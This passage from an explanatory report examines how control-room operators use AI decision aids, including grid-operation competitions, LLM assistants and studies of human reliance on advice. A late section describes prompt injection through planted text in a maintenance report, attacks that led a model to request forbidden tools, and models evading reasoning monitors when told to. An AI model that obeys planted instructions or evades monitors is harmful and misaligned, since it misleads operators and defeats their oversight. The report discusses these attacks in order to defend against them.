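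Reducing alarms can also be dangerous, because an operator who relies too much on a tool will take its silence to mean that all is well, even when the tool cannot judge the situation, as at LaGuardia.

### Are the tool's probabilities right?

The threshold formula works only if the tool's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the predicted events happen. If a calibrated tool gives a 70 percent chance of an overload on 200 occasions, an overload should follow on about 140 of them.

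To measure calibration, developers group past predictions by their stated probability and compare each group with what happened. In this invented example, a tool has made 1,000 predictions:

| Stated probability | Predictions | Average stated | Actual share of overloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 700 | 5% | 5% |
| 20–60% | 200 | 40% | 30% |
| 60–100% | 100 | 85% | 65% |

The expected calibration error, a common summary, is the average gap between the last two columns, weighted by each group's share of predictions. Here it is 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 20, or 4 percentage points. This average is low even though the tool is overconfident by 20 points in the top group, where most of its alarms would come from, so developers should look at the whole table.

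A well-calibrated tool can still be useless. For the plant above, a detector that gave every scan a hazard probability of 0.01 percent would be perfectly calibrated but would never distinguish a dangerous scan from a safe one.

Calibration can also fail when conditions change. Suppose developers calibrate a tool on pumps of which 10 percent are faulty, and better maintenance later cuts that share to 1 percent. Faulty and sound pumps still give the same kinds of readings as before. When the tool now gives a 50 percent chance of a fault, the real chance is about 8 percent. Readings that produce this estimate multiply the odds of a fault by nine. That raised the odds from 1:9 to 1:1 in the original pumps, but now raises them from 1:99 to only 1:11.

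Engineers can correct for a change in the fault rate if they know the new rate. If a sensor starts to drift, the same reading no longer indicates the same condition, and engineers need new cases with known outcomes. Those can be hard to get when the tool works, because when an operator acts on a warning and prevents an overload, the record contains a warning with no overload, as it would after a false alarm.

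### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's output into a set of possible answers and controls how often that set omits the correct one, without relying on the model's stated probabilities. For a model that estimates why a power line has disconnected, the set would contain possible causes.

1. The developers set aside 99 past cases with known causes, which they did not use to train the model.
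2. They give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true cause. A high score means the model did badly.
3. They choose an acceptable error rate α, here 10 percent, and calculate a rank k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up if necessary. With n = 99 cases, k is 100 × 0.9, or 90.
4. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the 90th as the threshold. Say it is 0.85.
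5. For each new case, the tool displays every cause whose score would be 0.85 or less, which means every cause with a probability of at least 0.15.

If the model gives lightning a probability of 0.55, a tree 0.30, equipment failure 0.10 and anything else 0.05, the operator sees "lightning or tree". If it gives lightning 0.96, the operator sees only "lightning". When all four causes have similar probabilities, the tool displays all four, which amounts to "don't know".

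The set will contain the true cause at least 90 percent of the time if the new case comes from the same process as the 99 old ones. Its score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90, and in that case the set includes the true cause. This holds even if the model is poor, but the sets will then be large.

The 90 percent is an average over both new cases and the possible choices of the 99 old ones. The true figure varies from one choice of 99 to another, with a standard deviation of about 3 points. An error rate of 1 percent requires at least 99 old cases, and 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999, far more than a plant could collect for a failure that happens twice a decade. With too few cases, the system can meet the guarantee only by including every possible answer in its set.

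A method can also have a good average and still fail for one group of cases. If 95 percent of disconnections happen in ordinary weather, and the sets are right for 94 percent of those, the overall figure can reach 90 percent even when the sets are right for only 14 percent of disconnections in storms. Developers can set a separate threshold for storms, but they need enough storm cases to do so.

The guarantee does not hold when new cases no longer resemble the old ones, for instance after the grid's layout changes or a sensor fails. Some versions adjust the threshold after each mistake, which keeps the error rate near its target over the long run. They work only if the right answer is available soon afterwards, and they can still do badly during the first hours of an unfamiliar event.

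### What people do with prediction sets

Conformal sets are sets of possible answers that grow as the model becomes less certain. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) tested whether this variation in size helps people. In a pre-registered experiment, participants did classification tasks with either conformal sets or sets of a fixed size. Those with conformal sets were more accurate. Both kinds of set contained the right answer equally often, so the difference had to come from how they conveyed uncertainty. The experimenters also timed the answers, because a set could speed people up by narrowing the search or slow them down by giving them more to consider.

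That is encouraging for tools that sort cases into categories, but the tasks were not live operations, where a missed case may do far more harm than a needless check. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that the value of these sets for decisions remains unclear, because a coverage guarantee may have little to do with what the decision-maker is trying to achieve.

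With the costs given in the earlier pump example, the operator should shut the pump down whenever the probability of a fault exceeds 0.1. Suppose the tool estimates that probability at 0.12. With a conformal threshold of 0.85, the set excludes "faulty" because 0.12 is below the required 0.15, and the operator sees only "sound". The set may meet its guarantee and still lead the operator to keep the pump running, which is the more expensive action. A calibrated probability of 0.12 would have supported shutting it down. Sets are more attractive when nobody trusts the probabilities, or when the operator mainly needs a short list of causes to check.

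### Declining to answer

In selective prediction, a tool answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. Developers judge it by the share of cases it answers and its error rate on those cases. A tool might get 10 percent of its answers wrong if it answers every case, 4 percent if it answers the clearest 80 percent, and 1 percent if it answers only the clearest half. The error rate is lower partly because it excludes the hard cases, which are left to the operator.

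Confidence alone is also a poor trigger when the input is missing or broken, because a model can still assign high confidence to a meaningless answer. *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes a tool for assessing new connections to the power grid. The tool is meant to pass a case to a person if required inputs are missing, its calculation fails to converge or it cannot trace the numbers in its answer to a source. Such checks are easy to explain to an operator and don't depend on how well the model's confidence is calibrated.

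Selective prediction takes no account of who receives the case. Deferral, the choice to hand a case to the operator, should depend on whether the operator will do better. The tool should defer when:

operator's expected loss + cost of handing over < tool's expected loss

The following invented figures treat every error as equally costly and express the cost of handing over, which includes delay, in the same unit:

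| Situation | Tool's error rate | Operator's error rate | Cost of handing over | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator has extra information | 20% | 8% | 5% | Operator |
| Operator sees only the same data | 20% | 20% | 5% | Tool |
| Operator is overloaded | 20% | 30% | 5% | Tool |
| Tool is fairly sure, but a crew on site has told the operator the answer | 10% | 2% | 5% | Operator |

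Whether a tool should hand a case to the operator depends partly on how well the operator would handle it, so the tool should sometimes keep a case it is unsure about or hand over one it is fairly sure about. In a method called learning to defer, developers train the model on operators' past decisions as well as the right answers, so that it learns which cases operators handle better. The records of those decisions have to reflect the conditions of use. If they come from quiet shifts, the tool will overestimate how well a busy operator performs and hand over too many cases when the operator has little time for them. A designer can include current workload in the calculation or cap the number of cases handed over per hour. Under a cap, the tool should hand over the cases where the operator would improve the result most, which may not be the ones where the tool is least certain.

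If neither the tool nor the operator is good enough, a safe default may be better than relying on either. The Toledo refinery relied on alarms and operators' responses to stop the overflow. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that an interlock closing the feed valve at a high liquid level would have stopped it automatically, and warned that human intervention becomes unreliable as workload grows.

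Another way to save the operator's attention is to ask for it only when a mistake would matter. Woods, Grushin and colleagues (2024), in *Combining AI control systems and human decision support via robustness and criticality*, estimate an AI agent's margin, the number of random actions it could take at a given moment before its expected score fell significantly. They measure it in advance by inserting random actions into simulations, then link the results to a quick estimate the agent can calculate as it runs. In the Atari game *Beamrider*, reviewing only the 5 percent of moments with the smallest margin could have prevented 47 percent of the agent's losses. This is an upper bound in practice because it assumes the reviewer spots the mistake and knows the right move.

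### A competition in warning the operator

RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid, has organised competitions since 2019 in which AI agents run a simulated grid. In 2021 it began requiring the agents to warn a human operator before failing. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules and results.

Each agent ran a grid of 36 substations through 24 week-long scenarios in five-minute steps. An opponent program disconnected a line about once a day for two to eight hours. The agent failed if any customers lost power. The agent could raise an alarm for one of three areas, and the alarm was valid only if it came 10 to 60 minutes before the failure. The alarm score made up 30 percent of the total score, and the cost of running the grid the rest.

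| Result of the week | Alarm score |
|---|---|
| No failure | 100 |
| Failure after a valid alarm t minutes ahead | 100 × (1 − \|35 − t\| / 25) × F |
| Failure without a valid alarm | −200 |

F was 1 if the agent named the right area and 0.67 if not. The published scores fit a slightly more lenient formula that squares the fraction.

To prevent constant alarms, the organisers gave each agent an "attention budget" of at most three points. Each alarm used one point, and the agent regained 1.5 points a day. No operators took part, so the budget represented a person's patience.

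| | Winner (Xd_silly) | Runner-up (SupremaciaChina) |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks without failure | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Failures with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with too little budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |
| Alarm score | 51.9 | 31.2 |

The winning agent searched up to four actions ahead and raised an alarm only if it found no sequence that would relieve the overload. The runner-up reacted to overloads more directly and used up its budget faster. In some cases an agent's last alarm was well timed only because the agent had no budget left for a later one.

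The base-rate problem also applies here. The winning agent raised 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 in the simulated time it survived, and gave valid warning of five failures. Some of the other alarms may have marked real dangers that the agent then escaped, but an operator would still have had to investigate them. Judging by the individual scores, only one of the two agents' nine valid warnings named the right area. Marot and colleagues concluded that the agents were not yet trustworthy enough.

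Their follow-up experiment suggests that the failures of better agents may be harder to predict. They attached a simple alarm rule to an agent that never acted and to one that searched for good actions by simulation. Both agents failed in all 24 test scenarios. The rule successfully warned of 14 of the passive agent's failures and 10 of the active agent's. After they added a check of what would happen if another line were lost, the figures rose to 21 and 13. The active agent solves the obvious problems that cause the passive agent to fail, so its remaining failures are harder for a simple rule to foresee.

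### Later versions of the test

By 2023 the organisers had changed the question. Agents now had to flag particular lines whose loss they would be unable to handle, and to do so before the loss occurred. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* gives the default points for what happens in the hour after a line is lost:

| | Blackout | No blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Agent had raised an alert | +2 | −1 |
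| Agent had stayed silent | −10 | +1 |

Compared with silence, an alert scores 12 points more if a blackout follows and 2 points fewer if none does. By the threshold formula, an agent should raise an alert when the chance of a blackout after losing that line exceeds 2/14, or one in seven. The scoring makes explicit how bad the organisers consider a needless alert, so grid companies can dispute that judgement.

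*Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (Artelys, 2024) reports that the company's own agent won with 61.1 points for its alerts, against 49.0 and 46.6 for the next two. The second-placed agent ran the grid slightly better, so Artelys won because of its alerts. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) lists Artelys second among the 2023 entries, so the ranking may depend on the edition or leaderboard used.

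Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024), in *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, trained a separate model to predict an agent's failure from the state of the grid. They collected about 40,000 failures by three agents, one of which never acted, and trained the model to distinguish survival from failure in 25, 15 or 5 minutes. The best model correctly distinguished survival from failure 87 percent of the time, including on scenarios from a separate test environment. It was least certain 25 minutes before a failure, when it still gave survival an average probability of 38 percent.

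Half of the test cases were survivals, but in operation the share would be far higher. If one moment in 1,000 preceded a failure and the model classified 87 percent of both failures and survivals correctly, fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms would be real. The share of real alarms could be higher, because Lehna and colleagues picked survivals with heavily loaded lines, which are harder to tell from failures than those with lightly loaded lines.

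### How early a handover must come

A useful handover leaves enough time for the operator to notice it, understand the situation and choose an action, and for the action to take effect. In the line A example, the Last Time To Decide was 14:17 for switching and 14:08 for changing the output of two power stations. An operator who needs 10 minutes to understand and decide must get the case by 14:07 to use switching and by 13:58 to change the power stations' output. Starting up a power station can take a few hours, according to *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators*, so only a forecast can give enough warning when that is the remedy.

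Marot and colleagues chose 35 minutes before a failure as the ideal time to alert a grid operator who has to run a study before acting. They considered an alarm too late in the last 10 minutes and too vague more than an hour ahead. These limits are specialists' judgements rather than measured response times, and the team expected to adjust the 35 minutes in future competitions. The competition winner's three missed warnings all came ten minutes before the failure, often just after the opponent had disconnected an important line.

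In Lehna and colleagues' data, the loss of one particular line led to certain failure within 15 minutes and accounted for about a tenth of all failures. An alarm after the line was lost could not have prevented these failures. Operators can prepare for such a loss only if the tool warns them beforehand, for example with "if this line fails, I have no remedy". The 2023 rules reward this kind of conditional warning.

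The information in an alarm also affects how much time the operator needs. An alarm that identifies the threatened line and lists the remedies already tried can save several minutes of searching. One that names the wrong area, as most of the valid warnings in 2021 did, can delay work on the real problem by several minutes.

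## What can language models add in a control room?

Operators often have to read shift logs, procedures or messages from field crews to make sense of an alarm. Estimators and alarm detectors take only measurements and status signals. A large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to generate text, can also read these documents, connect them to an alarm and answer questions in ordinary language.

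Suppose a technician wrote in yesterday's log that the meter on line A has read low since a repair. A state estimator cannot use that sentence, but a language model could find it when the alarm shows 108 percent and warn the operator that the true load may be higher. In the 2003 blackout, the telephone calls from the Perry nuclear plant were also evidence in ordinary language, which FirstEnergy's alarm software could not have used even if it had been running.

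Designers can use a language model to find information, start conventional programs and explain the results, while leaving the calculations to those programs. Language models are poor replacements for the estimator because they can write a plausible number that no meter measured.

### One question from start to finish

At 14:03 the operator asks whether line A's meter is reliable and how the load has changed since 13:30. An assistant might handle the question like this:

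1. Search software compares the question with passages from logs and procedures and adds the closest matches to the model's input. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Here it finds the technician's note.
2. The model requests a tool, a conventional program that it can call. It writes the request in a fixed format: load on line A, 13:30 to 14:03.
3. A separate checking program confirms that the tool is on an approved list and that the times are valid, then runs the tool.
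4. The results go back to the model as numbered facts. F1 might be the highest load, 108 percent at 14:02.
5. The model writes an answer that refers to "F1" instead of giving the number. The checking program inserts the value with its unit, time and source.
6. The operator reads that the load has risen steadily and that the meter may read low, and sees the source of each statement.

Steps 2 to 5 follow the design in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026), which tests it on a computer model of the Greek transmission grid. The assistant has nine tools for tasks such as retrieving measurements and simulating power flows. It cannot switch lines, and it needs the operator's approval to use the three tools that start a forecast or simulate the loss of a line.

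With Mistral-Nemo 12B, a small model, the assistant completed 93.7 percent of 590 test runs. To see what each part contributed, Mylonas and colleagues also removed the checking program, and then replaced the model with keyword rules:

| | Model and checking program | Model alone | Keyword rules and checking program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right tool chosen | 96.8% | 95.2% | 77.4% |
| Ordinary questions answered correctly | 92.5% | 47.3% | 77.4% |
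| Answers whose numbers all came from the data | 100% | 39.2% | 100% |
| Runs with an unapproved action | 0 | 45 | 0 |

Without the checking program, the model still chose the right tool, but most of its answers contained numbers that the data did not support. Keyword rules could select only one tool, so they failed all 12 tasks that needed two in sequence. On the other 50 questions they succeeded 96 percent of the time, slightly more often than the model did in the main test. The test questions came from templates, which suits keyword rules. Real operators phrase questions less predictably, so the model's advantage over the rules is probably larger in practice.

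In 11 of 310 ordinary runs, the model requested the wrong data, such as the generation forecast instead of the demand forecast, or data for the neighbouring hour. Every number in those answers was real. Each answer also named its source and time, so an attentive operator could have caught the mistake. Mylonas and colleagues have not yet tested whether operators catch such mistakes, but plan to in a simulated control room.

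### An assistant for a particle detector

The ALICE experiment at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, uses a detector called FIT to register when particles collide. ALICE cannot collect physics data without FIT, and operators monitor it around the clock. If some of its channels deliver poor data, the cause may be a brief communication fault, a wrong setting or broken hardware. The operator has to compare several screens and written procedures to find out which.

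*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that would receive live readings from the detector's electronics and control system. Simple statistics and fixed rules would detect anomalies, and a classifier trained on past incidents would rate their severity. A language model would use that rating when explaining the problem and suggesting what to do, but could not change the rating.

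At first, the assistant would only read data and give advice. Later, operators would get buttons for a few pre-approved commands, such as resetting certain circuit boards. The assistant would propose a command, justify it and show the low-level operations involved. After the operator confirmed, a conventional program would check the detector's state and block the command if it was unsafe.

The design has no results yet. Mermer and colleagues plan to compare how long operators take to diagnose incidents with and without the assistant. If operators choose when to use it, they may turn to it mainly for hard cases, which would make the assistant look slow. They also plan to let operators rate each suggestion as correct, partially correct or incorrect, but an operator can misjudge a plausible suggestion. Choosing at random which incidents are diagnosed with the assistant, and having experts review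 the incidents later, would give better evidence.

### Chatbot or dashboard?

Operators already have screens full of charts and tables, so a language model is useful only if asking it questions works better than reading those screens. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* with 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries. Each manager used either a dashboard or a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o to access the same invented factory data. The assignment procedure balanced the two groups for self-rated data skills and familiarity with each kind of tool.

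All participants did three tasks in the same order. They first had to find the day in May with the highest energy consumption, then choose the two cutting machines that would benefit most from switching off automatically when idle. Finally, they had to assign three repair crews to three machines, using about 16 indicators and a rule against choosing two machines of the same type. After each task, they rated their workload on a standard questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index.

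| | Easy task | Medium task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score, chatbot | 93% | 87% | 47% |
| Accuracy score, dashboard | 86% | 83% | 50% |
| Average time, chatbot | 81 s | 209 s | 380 s |
| Average time, dashboard | 118 s | 181 s | 339 s |
| Extra workload with the dashboard (statistical model's scale) | 1.74 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

The chatbot clearly saved time on the easy task. It was slower on average on the other two, but those differences could be due to chance, as could the overall difference in accuracy. The chatbot's advantage in workload shrank by more than half. Figliè and colleagues suggest that a dashboard keeps many figures in view, while chatbot users have to remember earlier answers or scroll back to them. Because the tasks came in a fixed order, another possible explanation is that people needed practice with the dashboard and had gained some by the third task.

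Chatbot users were more willing than dashboard users to act on their tool's information after checking it with another tool, but neither group was more willing to act without that check. Figliè and colleagues recommend combining chatbots and dashboards, for instance with a chatbot that opens the relevant chart.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models are much more capable. One of them might solve the hard task in a single request, which could raise the 47 percent considerably. The user would still have to check an answer based on 16 indicators, and a dashboard may help most with that check. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about control rooms, because the participants were managers who worked with static data and had no alarms to respond to.

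### Nuclear plants, air traffic and power grids

The nuclear industry has moved fastest, judging by its announcements. Atomic Canyon launched NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, in August 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). Nearly all 94 US reactors have had the chance to bring AI into their operations and most have done so, according to IEEE Spectrum, as quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). But adoption is weak evidence that operators make better decisions. Patel (2026), in *What Does Fleetwide AI Actually Mean for the U.S. Nuclear Industry?*, describes the need as finding the right information in decades of operating experience, research and regulatory guidance, which is useful but seldom urgent.

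Support for live decisions is at an earlier stage. Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reports that the companies Nuclearn and GSE Solutions plan to develop it using training simulators. Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to support power grid operators in real time.

The measured results come from exams, transcripts and simulations. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) tested an open model with extra training and document retrieval. The model answered 79.8 percent of questions correctly and passed 8 of 14 exams. The questions covered engineering fundamentals but not emergency procedures, and the study recommends such a model only for an assistive role.

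*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine models' instructions with those of a human controller. The best setup scored 0.31 on a 0-to-1 measure of how closely the wording matched. This test is crude because a safe instruction in different words scores badly. More worryingly, all the models did much better when given the real conversation so far instead of their own earlier output, which suggests that their mistakes build up. The study recommends keeping current models out of live control and using them to screen recordings, draft routine messages and support training.

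In *Large Language Model Assisted Operational Monitoring for Battery Energy Storage* (2026), the language model turns an operator's question into a read-only database query, and ordinary code compares the results with the limits for voltage, power and battery charge. The study tested this setup on a simulated local grid.

### Contradictory documents, missing data and stated confidence

An old procedure may still give a limit that a newer one has changed. *ConflictScore* (2026) tested whether models detect contradictory evidence. GPT-5.4-mini found 90 percent of the conflicts and wrongly reported one in about 4 percent of the cases without any. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did about as well. These are small models, so larger ones may do better. But more than half of the test cases contained a conflict. If only 1 percent of an assistant's searches returned conflicting evidence, about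 four in five of its warnings would be false at these error rates.

A plant could instead look for contradictions in advance, when people have time to check each one. *CLASH* (2026) describes a two-stage method that uses language models to find contradictions in collections of policy documents.

Relevant evidence can also get lost among irrelevant documents. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six leading models 41 questions about invented financial documents. Each model took the questions once with only the relevant documents and once with the whole collection. The last column covers the questions designed to need the most linked look-ups.

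| Model | Relevant documents only | Whole collection | Whole collection, longest chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 82.9% | 78.9% | 66.7% |
| Fable 5 | 89.4% | 77.9% | 71.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.4% | 80.5% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 87.0% | 74.0% | 52.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 85.2% | 67.5% | 38.1% |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 82.9% | 74.0% | 47.6% |

All six models did worse with the whole collection. The grading software rejected some correct answers because of their format, so the true scores are probably somewhat higher. The differences between models are mostly too small to rank them. The test did not include OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra, so it is unclear how much of the problem remains.

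The models' stated confidence gave little warning of wrong answers. With the whole collection, 72 percent of the wrong answers had a confidence of at least 80 out of 100. A provisional regrading reduced that share to about 50 percent.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, found large differences between models. They asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and calculated the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and someone who guesses among four answers and says "25 percent" would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer, but five models did worse than the guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and was newer than several Google models that beat it. Larger models generally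 did better than smaller ones of the same generation.

Newer and stronger models can still be badly overconfident on hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open mathematical problems that it gave at least an even chance of solving. It predicted that it would solve 62 percent of them but solved 10 percent. The selection probably widened the gap, because it favoured problems whose difficulty the model had underestimated.

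*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that we should expect such results, because a model learns how people express confidence, not how often confident people are right. This is slightly overstated, since the best models in *ConfidenceBench* gave informative probabilities. Still, a plant needs to measure calibration on its own cases before it relies on a model's percentages. It should measure again after each update, because *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that updates can change both the answers and their calibration.

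The clearest failure in the Greek grid test involved missing data. Without the checking program, Mistral-Nemo invented values in all 30 runs with no data. Newer models may well do better. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra asks questions when the answer could change the outcome, but that describes everyday tasks, not control rooms. The checking program does not depend on the model's judgement, because it counts the readings and replaces the answer with an error message if fewer than half are present. Otherwise, the operator gets an answer with a warning, though the missing readings may include the peak load.

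### Delay, variation, old documents and hidden instructions

The Greek grid assistant typically answered in 1.9 seconds for one user and 6.9 seconds when eight used it at once, though more hardware would shorten the queue. These delays are acceptable for an overloaded line but not for collision avoidance. Harder searches take longer, and a time limit can reduce accuracy. In Sánchez's test, Fable 5 was right 72 percent of the time when it had to answer because its search budget had run out, and 87 percent of the time otherwise, although the harder questions probably used up the budget more often. People add more delay than the software. The chatbot users in the factory experiment needed over six minutes for the hard task, and an operator who took that long after the 14:02 alarm on line A would miss the 14:08 deadline for changing the power stations' output.

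Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Lowering a setting called temperature reduces the randomness. When Mylonas and colleagues raised it from 0 to 0.7, the share of runs with the right tool fell from 96.8 to 91.9 percent. A temperature of zero makes answers more repeatable, including wrong ones, and some commercial models do not let users set it. Asking several models and comparing their answers helps only if they make different mistakes. In Sánchez's test of six models, when any model failed a question, at least four failed it 47 percent of the time. The regrading cut this to 14 percent, but the errors were still correlated.

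Someone must be responsible for outdated documents. In the ALICE design, experts give each document a period of validity and retire or mark it when a new version replaces it. The assistant shows the version and date of every passage it uses. This works only if the experts keep the documents current. A procedure can be within its period of validity and still be wrong, for example because someone rewired a cabinet last week and has not updated the drawing.

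Attackers can also plant instructions in retrieved text, which is known as prompt injection. Someone could add a sentence to a maintenance report telling the assistant to describe line A as safe. The model receives the operator's question and the report as text in the same input, so it may follow the planted instruction. The main defence is to limit what the model can do. In the Greek grid test, attacks led the model to request forbidden tools 15 times, and the checking program blocked every request. But only one of the 14 attack tasks hid an instruction in retrieved text.

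The checking program also controls only actions and numbers, while the model still writes the explanation. An attacker might get it to write "no action needed" beside a genuine reading of 108 percent. Similar errors can occur without an attack, as in a case Sánchez describes where Fable 5 combined accurate tables with false statements about how a study worked. Developers can add a second program that checks the model's reasoning for signs of trouble, but OpenAI found that Astra models could evade such monitors when told to. Another defence is to give the assistant only approved documents, as the ALICE team plans to do. However, stricter approval delays the assistant's access to recent information, such as a note a technician wrote an hour ago.

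## What do operators do with the advice?

Whether advice helps or does harm depends on whether the operator accepts it. To study this, researchers give people advice that is sometimes wrong and record whether they accept or override it. Accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance, and overriding right advice is called under-reliance.

Team accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct, does not show the difference between these outcomes. Suppose two operators each answer 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a meter is faulty, using a tool that is right on 80 of them.

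| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 80 | 65 |
| Right advice overridden | 0 | 15 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 20 | 5 |
| Wrong advice overridden | 0 | 15 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 80 |

Operator A accepts all of the tool's advice, while Operator B catches three quarters of its mistakes but also rejects some good advice. Their scores are equal only at the tool's current accuracy. If frozen sensors cut that accuracy to 50 percent and both operators kept their habits, A would get 50 of 100 decisions right and B would get 78. If an update raised it to 95 percent, A would get 95 right and B would get 81.

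For yes-or-no decisions, the relationship is:

accuracy = a · r + (1 − a) · w

Here a is the share of advice that is right, r is the share of right advice that the operator accepts, and w is the share of wrong advice that the operator overrides. When a tool is right more than half the time, getting operators to accept more of its advice, whether right or wrong, will raise team accuracy. A new display can therefore improve team accuracy without helping operators recognise the tool's mistakes.

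Even the four outcomes don't show whether the advice changed anything, because an operator who accepts right advice may have reached the same answer alone. In many experiments, participants therefore answer both before and after seeing the advice. Researchers then count how often people switch from a wrong answer to right advice, and how often they keep a right answer against wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance in similar ways in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), and 20 of those studies collected an answer before the advice. They also warn that a person's stated trust in a tool is a poor guide to whether they use it well. For example, the trust score of 69 out of 100 from TenneT's operators gives little idea of whether they would have caught a bad plan.

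The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount contradictory information. People may act on wrong advice, or they may miss a problem because the tool has not flagged it. FirstEnergy's operators made the second kind of error in 2003, when their alarm screen showed no new alarms. Experiments that always present advice can only measure the first kind.

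### Are people and AI better together?

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. The two analyses have almost no experiments in common.

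The effects below are differences in average performance divided by the standard deviation, so 0.5 means half a standard deviation.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Combination compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. In the 2026 analysis, the last row is based on only 171 of 1,955 measured effects, because most of the experiments did not test the AI alone.

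In the 2024 analysis, the combination of human and AI scored 0.27 below the better of the two alone when people had to choose from a fixed set of options, and 0.19 above it when they had to create something, such as a text or an image. The gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Most of an operator's work with a decision support system involves choosing from fixed options.

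It mattered even more who was better alone. Combinations beat both parties by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, and fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design and an equally accurate AI for two different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identify birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

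Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who could barely tell fake reviews from real ones had little basis for overriding the AI, and their overrides made the results worse.

The comparison with the better party is slightly biased against the combination, because picking the winner of each experiment partly selects for luck. It may also be less relevant to a control room, where the law or the operating company may not allow the tool to act alone. The result is still a warning, because the person made the final decision in over 95 percent of the AI systems studied, as an operator does. But these experiments measure average performance, and one reason to keep an operator is the rare case in which the tool is badly wrong.

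### When a tool's sources agree

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people catch more errors when a tool shows what each of its sources suggested as well as its overall conclusion. The 240 participants had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars but did not do so professionally.

Each participant looked at 16 cars and decided whether each asking price was reasonable or too high. They saw photographs, technical data and advice from the language model GPT-5.1. The experimenters had queried the model three times about each car, once with only the photographs, once with only the technical data and once with both, and used the last answer as the overall advice. Three automotive experts had independently judged the prices, and their judgments served as the right answers.

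The experimenters then chose 64 cars so that the overall advice was right for exactly 75 percent of the cars on which the two partial assessments agreed, and for the same share of those on which they disagreed. Agreement therefore gave no information about whether the advice was right, so any effect of showing it had to come from how people reacted to seeing it.

Four groups of 60 people saw different displays. The figures are percentages of all decisions:

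| Display | Right advice accepted | Right advice overridden | Wrong advice accepted | Wrong advice overridden | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 50.8 | 24.2 | 14.1 | 10.9 | 61.8 |
| With both partial assessments | 54.1 | 20.9 | 15.9 | 9.1 | 63.1 |
| With an explanation | 53.9 | 21.1 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 63.9 |
| With partial assessments and explanations | 58.0 | 17.0 | 16.1 | 8.9 | 66.9 |

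The other columns show that people with richer displays mainly accepted more advice, both right and wrong, although the last column alone suggests that the displays improved their decisions. From the first group to the last, acceptance rose from 68 to 77 percent for right advice and from 56 to 65 percent for wrong advice. The last group was about as bad as the first at telling right advice from wrong. All four groups would have done better by accepting all the advice, which would have made 75 percent of their decisions correct.

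Explanations raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, which was just statistically significant in the planned test. The partial assessments raised it by 2.2 points, which could be chance. Their effect on behaviour was clearer, and it depended entirely on whether they agreed:

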